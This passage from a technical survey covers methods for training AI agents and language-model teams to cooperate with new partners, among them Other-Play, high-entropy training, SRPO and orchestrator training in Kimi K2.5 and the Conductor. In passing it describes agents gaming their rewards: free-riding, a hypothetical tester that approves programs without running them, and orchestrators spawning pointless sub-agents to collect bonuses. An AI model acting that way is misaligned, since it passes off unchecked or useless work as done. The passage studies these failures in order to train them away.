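| MAD | 72.45 | 75.96 | 3.51 |
| AutoGen | 79.14 | 82.15 | 3.01 |

The model also improved by about two points when working alone, so only part of the gain in the two systems can come from better teamwork. The largest improvement, 10 points on AIME in AutoGen, amounts to three more problems out of 30. An analysis of failed debates on one set of science questions gives better evidence of teamwork. Failures between agents, such as ignoring what another agent had written, fell by 11.5 percentage points, compared with about 7 for formatting errors, repetition and similar faults. The accuracy scores are for whole systems, so they show that the training carries over to new tasks and roles, but not how well the model works with a particular new teammate.

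Yuan and colleagues also trained models against a fixed expert opponent. The model trained this way on noughts and crosses beat the self-play version at that game, but scored 12.2 on a larger version of Hanabi, where the self-play version scored 29.8. The poker model trained this way scored zero on every game except the simplified poker it had practised. So a partner that keeps changing as it learns provides some variety on its own, although the laser tag results showed that this may not be enough.

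### Choosing what to vary

| Method | What the developer must supply | Main cost | New partners in the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fictitious co-play | The task | Several self-play teams for each task | People; agents from other methods |
| ROTATE | The task and the size of the competence bonus | A new teammate and best response in every pass | Self-play, BRDiv and hand-written agents; imitations of people |
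| NestRL | A hand-written partner for each convention | A population of adaptive partners | Adaptive agents from new seeds; 25 people |
| CooT | A list of events that partners may care about | Many partners and best responses, then several games with each new partner | Agents with similar hidden preferences; 36 people |
| Cross-environment cooperation | A generator of solvable tasks | Long training of one agent (3 billion steps in Overcooked) | Agents from other seeds and methods; 80 people |
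| MARSHAL | Games that exercise the right skills | Self-play training of one language model | Two multi-agent systems |

No study compares all of these methods with the same partners, so the scores don't give an overall ranking. The choice of method depends largely on what the developer can predict. If the possible conventions are few and known, as with recipes, hand-written partners are a good place to start because they take little effort. If the conventions are unknown, ROTATE can search for partners that use them, but only among those its training procedure can produce. A developer can use a task generator without knowing anything about the partners, but it protects only against habits that a change of task disrupts.

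Training several complete teams of language models just to use them as partners would often cost too much. Developers can more cheaply draw partners from a pool of other companies' models, which already differ in skill and habits, without training any themselves. Such a pool covers only the habits those models have. The results with GPT-6.1 suggest adding partners that adapt and partners that can do only part of the job.

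## Changing the training objective so that partners matter less

The methods in the previous section need a supply of partners or tasks. A developer can instead change what the agents maximise, so that a policy that suits only one partner scores badly during training.

### Other-Play: relabelling the partner

Hu and colleagues' method, Other-Play, is based on the symmetries of a task, which are relabellings of its states, actions and observations that leave the rules and rewards unchanged. In the lever game, swapping two of the levers that give a reward of 1.0 is a symmetry, but swapping one of them with the 0.9 lever is not, because it changes the rewards. In Hanabi the five colours are interchangeable, so every reordering of them is a symmetry.

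Self-play maximises J(π₁, π₂), the expected score of two policies trained together. Other-Play maximises

J_OP(π) = E_φ [ J(π₁, φ(π₂)) ]

where φ is a symmetry drawn at random and φ(π₂) is the partner's policy after the relabelling. If both agents have learned to pull lever 3, the relabelled partner pulls any of the nine 1.0 levers with equal probability, and the pair scores only 1/9.

To solve the whole game, let q be the probability that each agent pulls the 0.9 lever. Relabelling spreads the partner's remaining probability evenly over the other nine levers, so

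J_OP = 0.9q² + (1 − q)² / 9

This is about 0.11 at q = 0 and 0.9 at q = 1. The curve is U-shaped, so its maximum is at one end, and the best policy is to always pull the 0.9 lever. In 30 training runs, Hu and colleagues' agents settled on that lever and coordinated as well with partners from other runs as with their own.

In larger games, the training system gives each agent its own random relabelling at the start of every game. In Hanabi, one player's red may be the other's blue, and the system translates between them. A convention such as "red means discard your first card" then usually fails, because the partner receives a hint about a different colour.

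Hu and colleagues also proved that if the designer of one agent uses Other-Play, the designer of its partner has no better option than to use it too. The proof assumes that labels carry no information, so neither designer can count on the other to choose, say, the leftmost lever.

In 2020, Other-Play raised the average cross-play score in Hanabi from 2.52 to 15.32 across four network designs and left self-play scores almost unchanged. With a stronger base method, which also trains agents to predict whether their cards are playable, the cross-play score rose from 17.65 to 22.07. Twenty members of a board-game club averaged 15.75 points with an Other-Play agent and 9.15 with a self-play agent. The Other-Play agent did better in 15 of the 20 paired comparisons and worse in three.

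Some conventions survived Other-Play. One agent used a hint of any colour to tell its partner to play the fifth card. Reordering the colours does not change this rule, and another run could just as well choose the first card. *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs* (Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2025) cites *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021) for the general point that several incompatible policies can all maximise the Other-Play objective.

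The developer must also know the symmetries in advance, which is easy for coloured cards but hard for a team that communicates in text. In the software team, the system could swap symbols at random, so that the planner's asterisk sometimes reaches the coder as a hash sign. The planner would then do better to write "optional". But the developer would have to anticipate the planner's habit of using an asterisk, and most words are not interchangeable. Swapping "delete" and "keep", for example, changes the task.

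A developer can state the aim to a language model in words. Chirra and colleagues told their coding agents that partners might use different strategies, roles and signals, and warned them that the policy with the highest self-play score was not necessarily the best. This method needed no relabelling, but it relies on the model to work out which of its habits are arbitrary.

Removing arbitrary choices sometimes leaves agents with no way to choose. In the Card Alignment Game, from *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination*, two agents must pick the same card from five equivalent cards. Without further information, Other-Play agents can match only one time in five. The paper's method, MATE, lets each agent observe where its partner's network is directing its visual attention, and trains both to focus on the same object before they choose. Of the methods tested, MATE had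 the highest cross-play scores in this game, in a foraging task and in one OvercookedV2 kitchen. Agents from another company would not normally expose their attention, but agents that can write could announce which card they will take.

### High entropy: bringing every run to the same policy

Forkel and colleagues remove the need to know the symmetries. They use entropy, a measure of how random an agent's choices are:

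Ent(π) = −Σ π(a) log π(a)

Entropy is zero when an agent always takes the same action and highest when every action is equally likely. Many training algorithms give a small bonus for entropy to keep agents exploring. Forkel and colleagues make this bonus much larger. With weight α, each update follows the direction

∇J(π) + α · E[ Σ γᵗ ∇Ent(π(· | hₜ)) ]

They proved that every task of the Dec-POMDP kind has a finite threshold for α. Above it, three things hold:

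- There is exactly one joint policy at which the update is zero, so training can come to rest only there.
- That policy respects every symmetry of the task, which means that relabelling does not change it.
- Training reaches it from any starting point.

Separate training runs then produce the same joint policy, so pairing agents from different runs (cross-play) gives the same result as pairing agents from one run (self-play).

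The theorem assumes that the policy is a table, with a separate adjustable number for every action after every possible history, and that training follows the exact gradient in infinitely small steps. Real training uses neural networks, noisy gradient estimates and finite steps. An earlier version of the paper extended the theorem to noisy finite steps, but Forkel and colleagues found a mistake in the proof and now state that part as a conjecture.

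A small game from the paper shows the mechanism. Two agents each pick A, B or a safe action. They score 2 if both pick A or both pick B, −2 if one picks A and the other B, and 1 if either plays safe. Each self-play run settles on A or B, and agents paired from separate runs score 0 on average.

At a resting point of the entropy-weighted update, each action's probability is proportional to exp(Q(a)/α), where Q(a) is the action's average score with the current partner. For α = 1.2, both agents pick A 28% of the time, B 28% and the safe action 44%. Because the partner picks A and B equally often, each earns about 0.44 on average, while the safe action always earns 1. In Forkel and colleagues' experiments, the threshold for this game lay between 1.0 and 1.2.

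These random choices lower the pair's average score to about 0.69. Forkel and colleagues therefore make the policy greedy after training, so each agent always takes the action it had learned to take most often. Here both agents play safe every time and score 1. The greedy policy still respects the symmetries, and it can be good even if training left bad actions quite likely, as long as the best action was the most likely.

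Another common version of the bonus also rewards agents for reaching situations where they can act randomly later. If matching on A or B leads to an extra round with ten meaningless options, this version makes matching more attractive as α rises, so it can make separate runs differ more.

### Results in Hanabi, Overcooked and Yokai

Forkel and colleagues trained their agents with independent PPO (IPPO). The table gives greedy self-play and cross-play scores in Hanabi. The high coefficient was 0.05 for two to four players and 0.08 for five.

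| Players | Coefficient 0.01: self-play / cross-play | High coefficient: self-play / cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24.51 / 15.45 | 24.48 / 24.45 |
| 3 | 24.76 / 3.57 | 24.48 / 24.28 |
| 4 | 24.59 / 0.31 | 24.34 / 24.10 |
| 5 | 24.09 / 0.32 | 23.32 / 21.27 |

A different network design that processes public information separately from each player's private view raised the five-player cross-play score to 23.59. For two players, the best earlier cross-play score was 24.30, from a specialised method related to Off-Belief Learning. Forkel and colleagues' own version of Off-Belief Learning also reached 24.30, but each run took more than 240 hours on one graphics processor, while high-entropy IPPO took more than 40.

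The size of the two-player improvement is uncertain because each score comes from only four runs. In another experiment with the same listed settings and a coefficient of 0.01, cross-play averaged 22.78 instead of 15.45. With three or more players, the gap is too large for this uncertainty to matter.

A high coefficient was also not enough by itself. Another setting controls how much training relies on the critic's estimates of future reward. At a coefficient of 0.05, changing this setting from 0.9 to 0.5 left self-play at about 24.4 but lowered cross-play from 24.48 to 7.94. Small errors in the critic's estimates may make one of several equivalent options look better, and the agents can then adopt that option as a convention. Networks without a memory of earlier moves needed higher coefficients. A developer therefore has to measure cross-play while tuning.

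In some Overcooked kitchens, cross-play scores kept improving as the coefficient rose to 0.50, although earlier studies had used at most 0.1. In Yokai, the gap between self-play and cross-play closed only when the coefficient was so high that the agents could no longer learn to play well. Other-Play works better in Yokai. Wolski and colleagues' Other-Play agents averaged about 4.9 points with partners from other runs, slightly below the 5 points in self-play that the team treated as the minimum for a competent agent.

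A policy that every run reaches may still not suit outsiders, as Chirra and colleagues' Hanabi tests with human-like bots showed.

### Where high entropy misses the best policy

Forkel and colleagues give two examples in which no coefficient leads to the best symmetric policy. One is a version of the Cat & Dog game. When Alice loses 3 points for showing Bob the animal, the method works with a coefficient of 8.3. If she shows him the animal during training with this coefficient, he names it correctly about 70% of the time, gets it wrong 6% of the time and otherwise quits, for an average of 6.6 points. Alice therefore expects 3.6 points from showing him the animal, after subtracting the 3 points, and only 1 from quitting at once.

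If showing the animal subtracts 8 points, Alice expects to score −1.4 by showing it, so she quits and the greedy pair scores 1. They would score 2 if she showed the animal and Bob reliably named it, but he becomes reliable enough only at coefficients below about 4, where separate runs settle on incompatible signals.

The other example has the same structure as the lever game. With high entropy, a partner pulls each of the ten levers about a tenth of the time. A 1.0 lever then gives an average reward of about 0.10 and the 0.9 lever about 0.09, so the agents learn to prefer the 1.0 levers. They have no preference among the nine 1.0 levers, so even after the greedy step they match only one time in nine. High entropy stops the agents from breaking the symmetry, but unlike Other-Play, it does not lead them to the 0.9 lever, which avoids the problem.

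### Free-riding as a cause of poor cross-play

So far the agents have shared everything, including the cost of their work. Qu, Lanzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion*, study tasks in which each agent i receives a shared reward R minus a private cost for its own effort:

uᵢ = R(a₁, …, aₙ) − cᵢ(aᵢ)

In their simplest game, two agents each decide whether to contribute. If at least one does, the task succeeds and R is 1. An agent that contributes has 0.4 subtracted from its payoff. The table lists agent 1's payoff first, then agent 2's.

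| | Agent 2 contributes | Agent 2 does not |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 contributes** | 0.6, 0.6 | 0.6, 1 |
| **Agent 1 does not** | 1, 0.6 | 0, 0 |

If agent 1 contributes and agent 2 does not, neither gains by changing. Agent 1 would fall from 0.6 to 0, and agent 2 from 1 to 0.6. The reverse arrangement is equally stable, so separate training runs may settle on either. (A third equilibrium, in which each agent contributes 60% of the time, treats both alike.)

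Suppose run A ends with agent 1 contributing and run B with agent 2 contributing. The total payoffs are then:

| | Agent 2 from run A | Agent 2 from run B |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 from run A** | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| **Agent 1 from run B** | 0 | 1.6 |

Agent 1 from run B and agent 2 from run A each leave the work to the other, and both get nothing. With many runs, these failures form a checkerboard in the cross-play matrix. Incompatible conventions can look similar, but they usually make both mixed pairings of two runs fail. With free-riding, only one mixed pairing fails, and the other succeeds because it contains two contributors. Averaging the score over both pairings hides this difference.

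The division of labour gives the highest total because only one agent contributes, but a free-rider depends on meeting someone who will do the work. If the runs are split evenly between the two arrangements, mixed pairs succeed 75% of the time and average a total of 1.1. Two agents that always contribute succeed every time but total only 1.2, because one of them works unnecessarily. Eliminating free-riding therefore makes this team much more reliable but only slightly better off on average.

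Free-riding also occurs in language models. Zhang's survey lists it among five recurring failures in teams of language models, and *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (2025) measured it in ReMA, a training method that pairs a planning agent with a reasoning agent. The paper measured how much each agent's steps affected the reasoning that followed, and found that after joint training the reasoning agent contributed far less than the planning agent. Joint training also did not improve accuracy on the MATH500 test, which went from 75.0% to 74.4%, a difference of only three problems out of 500.

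### Practising with a slightly worse partner

Qu and colleagues' remedy is strategic risk aversion, which means preparing for the possibility that the partner behaves less helpfully than expected. Let x be an agent's policy and y its partner's. The agent maximises

V(x, y) = min over p of [ U(x, p) + (1/τ) · KL(p ‖ y) ] + ε · Ent(x)

Here U is the agent's expected payoff, and p is the policy of an imaginary adversary that takes the partner's place and tries to lower that payoff. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(p ‖ y) = Σ p log(p/y), measures how far the adversary's policy departs from the real partner's. A small τ keeps the adversary close to the partner, while a very large τ lets it do almost anything. The last term is an entropy bonus with weight ε.

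Consider a free-rider whose partner contributes 90% of the time. Its expected payoff is 0.9, which is better than the 0.6 it would get by contributing. The adversary can lower the value of free-riding by contributing less often. Ignoring the entropy bonus, the minimum is

−(1/τ) · log(0.9e^(−τ) + 0.1)

Contributing is worth 0.6 in every case, because the adversary cannot hurt an agent that does the work itself. Free-riding is worth 0.84 with τ = 1, so it still looks better, but with τ = 10 its value falls to 0.23 and contributing becomes the better choice.

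Qu and colleagues examine this game with ε = 0.2. Without risk aversion, in each of the two free-riding equilibria, one agent contributes about 88% of the time and the other about 20%. As τ rises, the two agents become more alike, and above about 0.8 only the symmetric equilibrium remains. At τ = 10, both contribute about 79% of the time and the task fails about 4% of the time.

The paper's theorem on free-riding generalises this result to two-player games with finitely many actions, a reward that stays the same when the players swap actions, and the same cost function for both. It defines the degree of free-riding, δ, as the difference between the two agents' expected costs. No equilibrium has a degree above δ if

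τ > 2(ε log n + v) · k² / (ε²δ²)

where n is the number of actions, v the range of possible payoffs and k the range of costs. This bound is very cautious. In the example, ruling out a degree above 0.1 requires τ to exceed about 1,230, although free-riding actually disappears at about 0.8. The theorem shows that enough risk aversion works but does not tell a developer how much to use.

A separate theorem covers tasks in which the shared reward depends on the sum of the agents' actions. If the reward is a quadratic function with a single peak, the penalty for effort is also quadratic, and τ stays below a limit, then the expected shared reward always rises with τ.

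Take two robots pushing an object to a target 1 unit away. The shared reward is −½(a₁ + a₂ − 1)² and each robot pays ½aᵢ² for its own effort. With ε = 1, each robot pushes with an average force of

1 / (3 − τ/2)

Without risk aversion, each robot pushes with a force of 1/3, so together they supply only two thirds of the force needed. At τ = 1 each pushes with 0.4, the force that maximizes their total payoff. As τ approaches its limit of 2, the force approaches 0.5. More risk aversion always raises the shared reward here, because the object gets closer to the target on average, but beyond τ = 1 the extra effort outweighs that gain and the agents' own payoffs fall.

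### SRPO

Finding the worst partner exactly would take too much computation, so Qu and colleagues train the adversary as another agent. Their algorithm, Strategically Risk-Averse Policy Optimization (SRPO), works as follows:

1. Give each agent an adversary that plays its partner's part.
2. Run practice games between the agent and its adversary.
3. Update the agent with PPO to increase its own reward.
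4. Update the adversary to reduce that reward, with a penalty for moving away from the real partner's current policy.
5. Repeat for every agent. As the real partners improve, the policies to which the adversaries must stay close improve too.

In the software team, a tester that approves programs without running them would practise with a coder that makes somewhat more mistakes than the real one, so approving everything would earn less reward. The penalty stops the adversarial coder from writing nonsense, which would teach the tester little.

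With the same number of practice games, SRPO takes about twice as long to train as IPPO. When the agents are interchangeable, using one shared policy and one shared adversary can remove the extra training time.

Qu and colleagues proved that a simplified version of SRPO converges in two-player matrix games, but the proof requires strict conditions. In the contribution game, these hold only if ε is above about 2.2, more than ten times the value in the example. Most of the support for SRPO therefore comes from experiments.

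#### Overcooked, Tag and the warehouse

The Overcooked experiment used a 5 × 5 kitchen in which agents share 1 point for picking up an onion and 10 for putting it in the pot. Each agent loses 0.2 points for every move and 2 for a collision. In all 30 IPPO runs, one agent learned to avoid moving while the other did the work, and the cross-play matrix had the checkerboard pattern. With SRPO at τ = 10, both agents worked and scored higher, and changing partners made little difference. Free-riding returned when τ was small, but SRPO beat IPPO over a wide range of τ values.

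Fictitious co-play did not solve the problem in this kitchen. Its pool contained 30 partners from ten self-play runs, but the runs had ended in similar policies. The new agent learned to let these partners do all the work and scored poorly when paired with another agent like itself. A larger pool helps only if it includes partners that leave some of the work to the new agent.

In Tag, two chasers share a reward for catching a runner that no longer learns. IPPO did well with its training partner and runner but much worse with new ones. SRPO scored slightly lower in training, but its score dropped much less when the partner or runner changed. The theorem about shared rewards does not cover Tag, so SRPO's lower training score is not surprising.

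In the warehouse experiment, four robots learned to deliver goods without colliding, and the researchers then used the same policies with up to ten. SRPO did as well as IPPO with the original four. With more robots, IPPO's delivery rate fell quickly as they got in each other's way, while SRPO's stayed higher. SRPO also did better in the ten-robot cross-play test, where half of the robots used a policy from one training run and half used a policy from another. The experiment tested only larger teams of the same type of robot doing the same job, not teams with a new role, such as a robot that packs the goods.

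#### Debate between language models

Qu and colleagues also trained four small Qwen models to debate the school-level problems in GSM8K. Two agents first answered separately, then read both answers and revised their own in two further rounds. The researchers trained each model with IPPO and with SRPO, then paired models of different sizes. The table gives the percentage of problems on which both agents ended with the right answer.

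| Models | IPPO | SRPO | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B and 0.6B | 60.3 | 62.1 | 1.7 |
| 0.5B and 3B | 64.9 | 68.4 | 3.5 |
| 0.5B and 4B | 84.5 | 87.2 | 2.7 |
| 0.6B and 3B | 57.2 | 61.5 | 4.3 |
| 0.6B and 4B | 71.0 | 84.8 | 13.8 |
| 3B and 4B | 70.6 | 73.2 | 2.7 |

When the Qwen agents were paired with a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, their own accuracy rose by between 1.7 points (the 4B model) and 8.5 points (the 0.6B model). This is a stronger test than pairing two Qwen models, because Llama comes from another company and had received no debate training.

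When only one agent was right after the first round, SRPO pairs more often ended with both right and less often with both wrong. Qu and colleagues take this to mean that the agents were harder to mislead and better at persuading a mistaken partner. The scores also depend on how readily an agent defers to its partner. The 0.5B model reached 84.5% with the 4B model under IPPO, well above the 3B model's 70.6% with the same partner, so the weakest model was probably adopting its partner's answers. Deferring helps with a strong partner but would hurt with a confident, mistaken one. The experiment did not measure effort, so it does not show whether SRPO reduced free-riding in language models.

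The evidence for language models is preliminary in other ways. Each result comes from a single training run, and the margins of error cover only repeated testing of the same trained models. The largest model had 4 billion parameters, and there was only one task. IPPO was the only other training method in the comparison. In the game-playing tasks, Qu and colleagues tested fictitious co-play only in Overcooked. How SRPO compares with ROTATE or Other-Play is unknown.

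### Does high entropy make risk aversion unnecessary?

Forkel and colleagues found that raising the entropy coefficient improved cross-play in Overcooked. Qu and colleagues varied the coefficient in their own Overcooked kitchen and in Tag, but found that this did not produce agents that worked reliably with new partners. They conclude that entropy is not a principled solution to the problem.

Part of the conflict comes from differences between the tasks. Forkel and colleagues' agents share one reward, as their theorem requires. In Qu and colleagues' cooking task, each move lowers only the reward of the cook who makes it, so the theorem does not apply and each cook has a reason to leave the work to the other. But this penalty cannot explain the result in Tag, where the chasers share their reward.

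In the contribution game, entropy can also remove this kind of free-riding without risk aversion, since the free-riding equilibria disappear once ε exceeds about 0.25. Both agents then contribute slightly more than half the time, and the greedy step turns this into always contributing. But if the penalty for contributing rises from 0.4 to 0.6, high entropy makes both agents contribute slightly less than half the time. After the greedy step neither contributes, and both score zero. With risk aversion at τ = 10 and ε = 0.2, both still contribute about 75% of the time with this higher penalty, because an agent that does not expect help has a reason to do the work.

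Risk aversion has the opposite weakness in the lever game. If both agents already pull lever 3, an adversary that must stay close to the partner's behaviour also pulls lever 3, so the agents keep their convention. An adversary free to pull any lever would push the agent towards pulling all ten almost equally often, for a score of about 0.10. Neither version teaches the agent to choose the 0.9 lever. Risk aversion prepares an agent for a partner that does less work, rather than for one that follows another convention.

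Hanabi would be a good place to compare SRPO with high-entropy IPPO, but the existing results do not do so. Qu and colleagues used a smaller version of the game with three colours and three ranks, and found that SRPO's score fell with new partners, but by less than IPPO's. They trained both methods with an entropy coefficient of 0.001, whereas Forkel and colleagues' agents failed in cross-play at 0.01 and succeeded at 0.05. A fair test would run SRPO and high-entropy IPPO in the full game, and apply both the high coefficient and the greedy step to Qu and colleagues' tasks.

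The comparison has barely begun for language models, since Qu and colleagues set the entropy bonus to zero in the debate experiment. A large bonus for random word choices would probably ruin the text long before it removed any conventions. The bonus might work better on larger decisions with only a few options, such as which agent takes a task or whether a tester runs the program.

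## Training a coordinator over workers that change

The methods described so far update every agent in the team. A developer can instead train only the agent that assigns the work, known as the coordinator or orchestrator, and freeze, vary or replace the workers. In the software team, for example, the developer could train the planner and leave the weights of the coder and tester unchanged.

Training only the planner makes credit assignment easier, because only the planner's decisions need credit. It also makes the workers easier to swap. A frozen coder has never adapted to this planner, so it should work about as well with another planner of similar quality.

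The planner can still overfit to the coder. If the coder often forgets to handle empty files, the planner may learn to put a reminder in every plan. It may also learn to leave out details that this coder always gets right but a new coder might need. The workers also never learn to cooperate, so a tester that writes vague fault reports will keep writing them however much the planner improves.

Zhang says that training only the orchestrator takes the fewest resources and is the most common arrangement in practice. In Puppeteer, for example, an orchestrator learns which frozen agent to give the next piece of work. The survey also covers OWL, part of the work on optimising a planner and its worker agents.

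Freezing the workers removes only part of the credit problem. If the planner calls in a second coder and the program passes its tests, nothing in that attempt shows whether one coder would have been enough. Zhang considers this why an orchestrator's decisions are harder to credit than a worker's.

### Kimi K2.5: an orchestrator with frozen sub-agents

Kimi K2.5 can split a task among sub-agents that it creates as it works. According to Moonshot AI's technical report, *Kimi K2.5* (2026), reinforcement learning updates only the orchestrator. The sub-agents run on fixed checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved partway through training, and the algorithm treats their replies as observations, like the results of a web search. Moonshot chose this design to avoid unstable training and the credit assignment problem.

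An orchestrator that trains only on final results may never learn to delegate. Suppose it solves 60% of tasks alone but only 50% when it delegates, because its first instructions are poor. The reward then favours working alone, and the orchestrator gets no practice at writing better instructions. Park's game with a fixed partner contains the same trap. Moonshot calls this outcome serial collapse, and guards against it and a related problem with two extra terms in the reward:

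r = r_perf + λ₁ · r_parallel + λ₂ · r_finish

Here r_perf is the score for the final result, and r_parallel rewards the orchestrator for creating sub-agents. In the example, a bonus of 0.2 would raise the average reward for delegating to 0.7, above the 0.6 for working alone. But this bonus alone would also reward an orchestrator for creating many sub-agents with nothing useful to do, which Moonshot calls spurious parallelism. Therefore, r_finish rewards the orchestrator when sub-agents complete their subtasks.

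Moonshot gradually reduces λ₁ and λ₂ to zero, so that only the final result counts by the end of training. Otherwise the orchestrator could keep collecting r_finish by handing out trivial subtasks. The timing is probably hard to get right, because if delegation still solved only 55% of tasks when the bonuses ended, the orchestrator would have a reason to go back to working alone. According to Zhang, Moonshot has not published the schedule.

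A limit on running time discourages pointless delegation too. Moonshot divides a task into stages and counts what it calls critical steps:

critical steps = Σ over stages (orchestrator's steps + steps of the longest-running sub-agent)

If the orchestrator takes one step to create three sub-agents, which then take 10, 12 and 30 steps, the stage uses 31 critical steps. Dividing the same work more evenly, into 18, 17 and 17 steps, reduces this to 19. Adding a fourth sub-agent with a trivial job does not reduce the count, because the longest branch stays the same length.

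Moonshot also wrote training tasks that a single agent could hardly finish within its step limit, such as searches across many independent sources. The prompts did not tell the model to delegate, but delegating was the easiest way to finish within the limit.

In broad searches, the swarm achieved an F1 score of 79.0%, compared with 72.8% for a single agent. F1 combines the share of correct items that a system finds with the share of its returned items that are correct. The swarm also cut running time by a factor of up to 4.5. According to Kimi's product announcement, a swarm can use up to 100 sub-agents and make up to 1,500 tool calls.

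These comparisons with a single agent show the benefit of delegation, but they don't test whether the orchestrator could direct another company's models. Moonshot changed the workers during training, from small sub-agents to larger ones, but only to save computation. All the sub-agents ran on Moonshot's own checkpoints, which probably behave in many of the same ways as the orchestrator.

### Conductor: random pools of workers

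Nielsen, Cetin and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Orchestrate Agents in Natural Language with the Conductor*, trained a coordinator to direct models from several companies. The Conductor, developed at the Japanese company Sakana AI, has 7 billion parameters. It reads a question and writes a plan of up to five steps. Each step names a worker, gives it an instruction and lists which earlier replies that worker may read. The last worker's reply becomes the team's answer. For one programming puzzle, the Conductor assigned one model to devise an algorithm and another to read that model's reply and write the algorithm in Python. A plan received a reward of 1 if the team's answer was right, 0.5 if the answer was wrong, and 0 if the system could not read the plan.

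The pool had seven workers, three of them closed models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5) and four open-weight models, counting Qwen3-32B twice because it ran both with and without extended reasoning. The Conductor narrowly beat the best single worker on three sets of problems unlike those in training. It scored 93.3% against 90.8% on AIME 2025, a difference of less than one problem in 30. It scored 87.5% against 84.8% on graduate-level science questions, and 37.9% against 37.5% on BigCodeBench, a programming benchmark.

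To prepare the Conductor for changes in the pool, Nielsen and colleagues trained it further with a random subset of the workers for each question. In tests after this training, it did as well as before with only the closed models. With only the open models, which it had rarely used until then, it scored almost 10% higher than Claude Sonnet 4 did alone under the same limits on reasoning and length.

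The test questions were held out, but every model in the two test pools had also been in the training pool. Seven workers can form only 127 pools, so the random draws during training may have included both test pools. The result is good evidence that the Conductor can manage when some familiar workers are unavailable, but not that it can use a new one.

Other results suggest that a new worker would be harder for the Conductor to handle. When the researchers sent every step to GPT-5, the average on the three unfamiliar sets fell from 72.9% to 69.8%, only slightly above the 68.6% that GPT-5 scored by itself. Much of the Conductor's advantage therefore comes from choosing the right worker for each step. It learned to do this by trial and error, and its prompt identified the workers only by number. If a developer gave a new model an old number, the Conductor would presumably keep giving it the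 old model's work.

Nielsen and colleagues also used GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro as coordinators of the three closed models, without training them for the role. On LiveCodeBench, GPT-5 reached 67.4% and Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 70.3%, while the trained Conductor reached 83.9%. The untrained coordinators estimated the workers' abilities poorly. For instance, they had no information that Claude was weaker than GPT-5 on these programming problems. A trained Conductor would also lack such information about a model added to the pool later.

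A coordinator can correct some of these misjudgements if it sees the results of its plans. In one version, the Conductor reads the team's answer and may write a second plan. GPT-5 did worse than expected on BigCodeBench, and the second plans relied more on Claude and Gemini. This shift raised the score from 37.8% to 40.0%. The improvement is small, but the same feedback could help a coordinator find out what a new worker can do. A developer could test this by training the Conductor with six workers and adding the seventh after training.

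### Updating agents in turn

Freezing does not have to be permanent. In Sequential Agent Tuning, a method for teams without a coordinator, each agent learns in turn while the others stay fixed. Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026) introduced it in *Sequential Agent Tuning for Coordinator-Free Plug-and-Play Multi-LLM Training*. Each stage of training works as follows:

1. Record attempts by the current team.
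2. Update one agent, with a limit δ on the Kullback–Leibler divergence between its new and previous policies.
3. Update the next agent, giving the recorded attempts new weights to allow for the first agent's change.
4. Continue until every agent has had a turn, then record new attempts.

Xie and colleagues derived a lower bound on the team's improvement in a stage. Leaving out a term for sampling error, it is

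J(new) − J(old) ≥ Σ Lᵢ − [2γ / (1 − γ)²] · A_max · Σ √(δᵢ / 2) − [1 / (1 − γ)] · Σ ζᵢ

Lᵢ is the predicted gain from the i-th update, A_max is the largest possible advantage, and ζᵢ is the error from estimating advantages with older attempts. The first penalty accounts for how each update changes the situations the team meets. The proof assumes that advantages are bounded and that every agent stays within its limit in every situation, but the actual algorithm checks the limit for only most of the situations it samples.

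This result rarely guarantees improvement in practice, although the paper presents it as a guarantee of steady improvement. The case for the method therefore rests on its experiments. The limit δᵢ also caps the predicted gain, at A_max · √(2δᵢ) / (1 − γ) when the advantages are exact. The first penalty is γ / (1 − γ) times this cap, so the right-hand side is negative whenever the discount factor γ is above ½, however good the updates are. At γ = 0.9, the penalty is nine times the largest possible gain. Smaller updates do not help, because they shrink the gain and the penalty in the same proportion.

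#### Replacing agents with larger ones

Xie and colleagues also argue that a developer can replace an agent with a stronger model and keep the guarantee without retraining the others. The proof requires the replacement to start close to the old agent, so the method blends the two models' probabilities, giving the stronger model as much weight as that limit allows.

That limit can be tight. Suppose the old coder abbreviates variable names 90% of the time and the new one 10% of the time. With a limit of 0.01, the new coder must start by abbreviating them about 86% of the time. The guarantee therefore covers a newcomer that at first imitates its predecessor, which an unfamiliar partner would not normally do.

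The experiments began with three Qwen3-4B agents that had trained together, and training continued after each replacement. The table compares the results with those of the same line-up trained together from scratch. Scores are averages over two years of AIME and a test of how well models ask questions to gather information.

| Team | Swapped in, then trained further | Trained from scratch |
|---|---|---|
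| Three Qwen3-4B (the original team) | – | 56.5 |
| One replaced by Qwen3-0.6B | 51.9 | – |
| One replaced by LLaMA 3.1-8B | 55.9 | 55.5 |
| One replaced by Qwen3-8B | – | 57.5 |
| One replaced by Gemma-3-12B | 59.7 | – |
| Two replaced by Qwen3-8B | 66.9 | 66.5 |
| All three replaced by Qwen3-8B | 70.4 | – |

(The text of the paper gives scores 1.3 points lower than its table, but the differences between teams are the same.)

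Swapping in two 8B agents raised the score by 10.4 points. Nearly all of this gain seems to come from the new agents' greater skill, because the same team gained 10.0 points when trained from scratch. A higher score after swapping in a stronger model is weak evidence of partner generalisation, since the new model may do more of the work itself and make up for any misunderstandings.

The more useful comparison is between the two columns, where teams with late arrivals did as well as teams that had trained together throughout, both with two Qwen3-8B agents and with LLaMA. The small loss with LLaMA therefore seems to come from how much that model can contribute to this team, not from its late arrival. But these scores were measured after further training, so they show that a team can absorb a new member, not how well it would work with one at first. The results are also uneven. When the team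 was trained from scratch, one Qwen3-8B agent added only 1.0 point and a second added another 9.0, with no obvious explanation for the jump.

A better test would swap agents of equal skill, such as two Qwen3-4B agents from separate runs, and measure the score before any further training. If a developer has only a stronger replacement, a better measure than the change in score is regret, which ROTATE uses to choose partners. For example, a new coder could raise the software team's pass rate by 10 points and still leave it 15 points below what the same coder achieves with a planner trained for it, a regret of 15 points.

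### Learning strategies instead of weights

A team can also learn how to organise its work without changing any model. Pappu, Suzgun and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Organizing Agent Teams Learn to Reason Together*, had teams of three language models develop written strategies, which set out who takes part in each phase of a discussion, what each member does and what information the members share. The learning works as follows:

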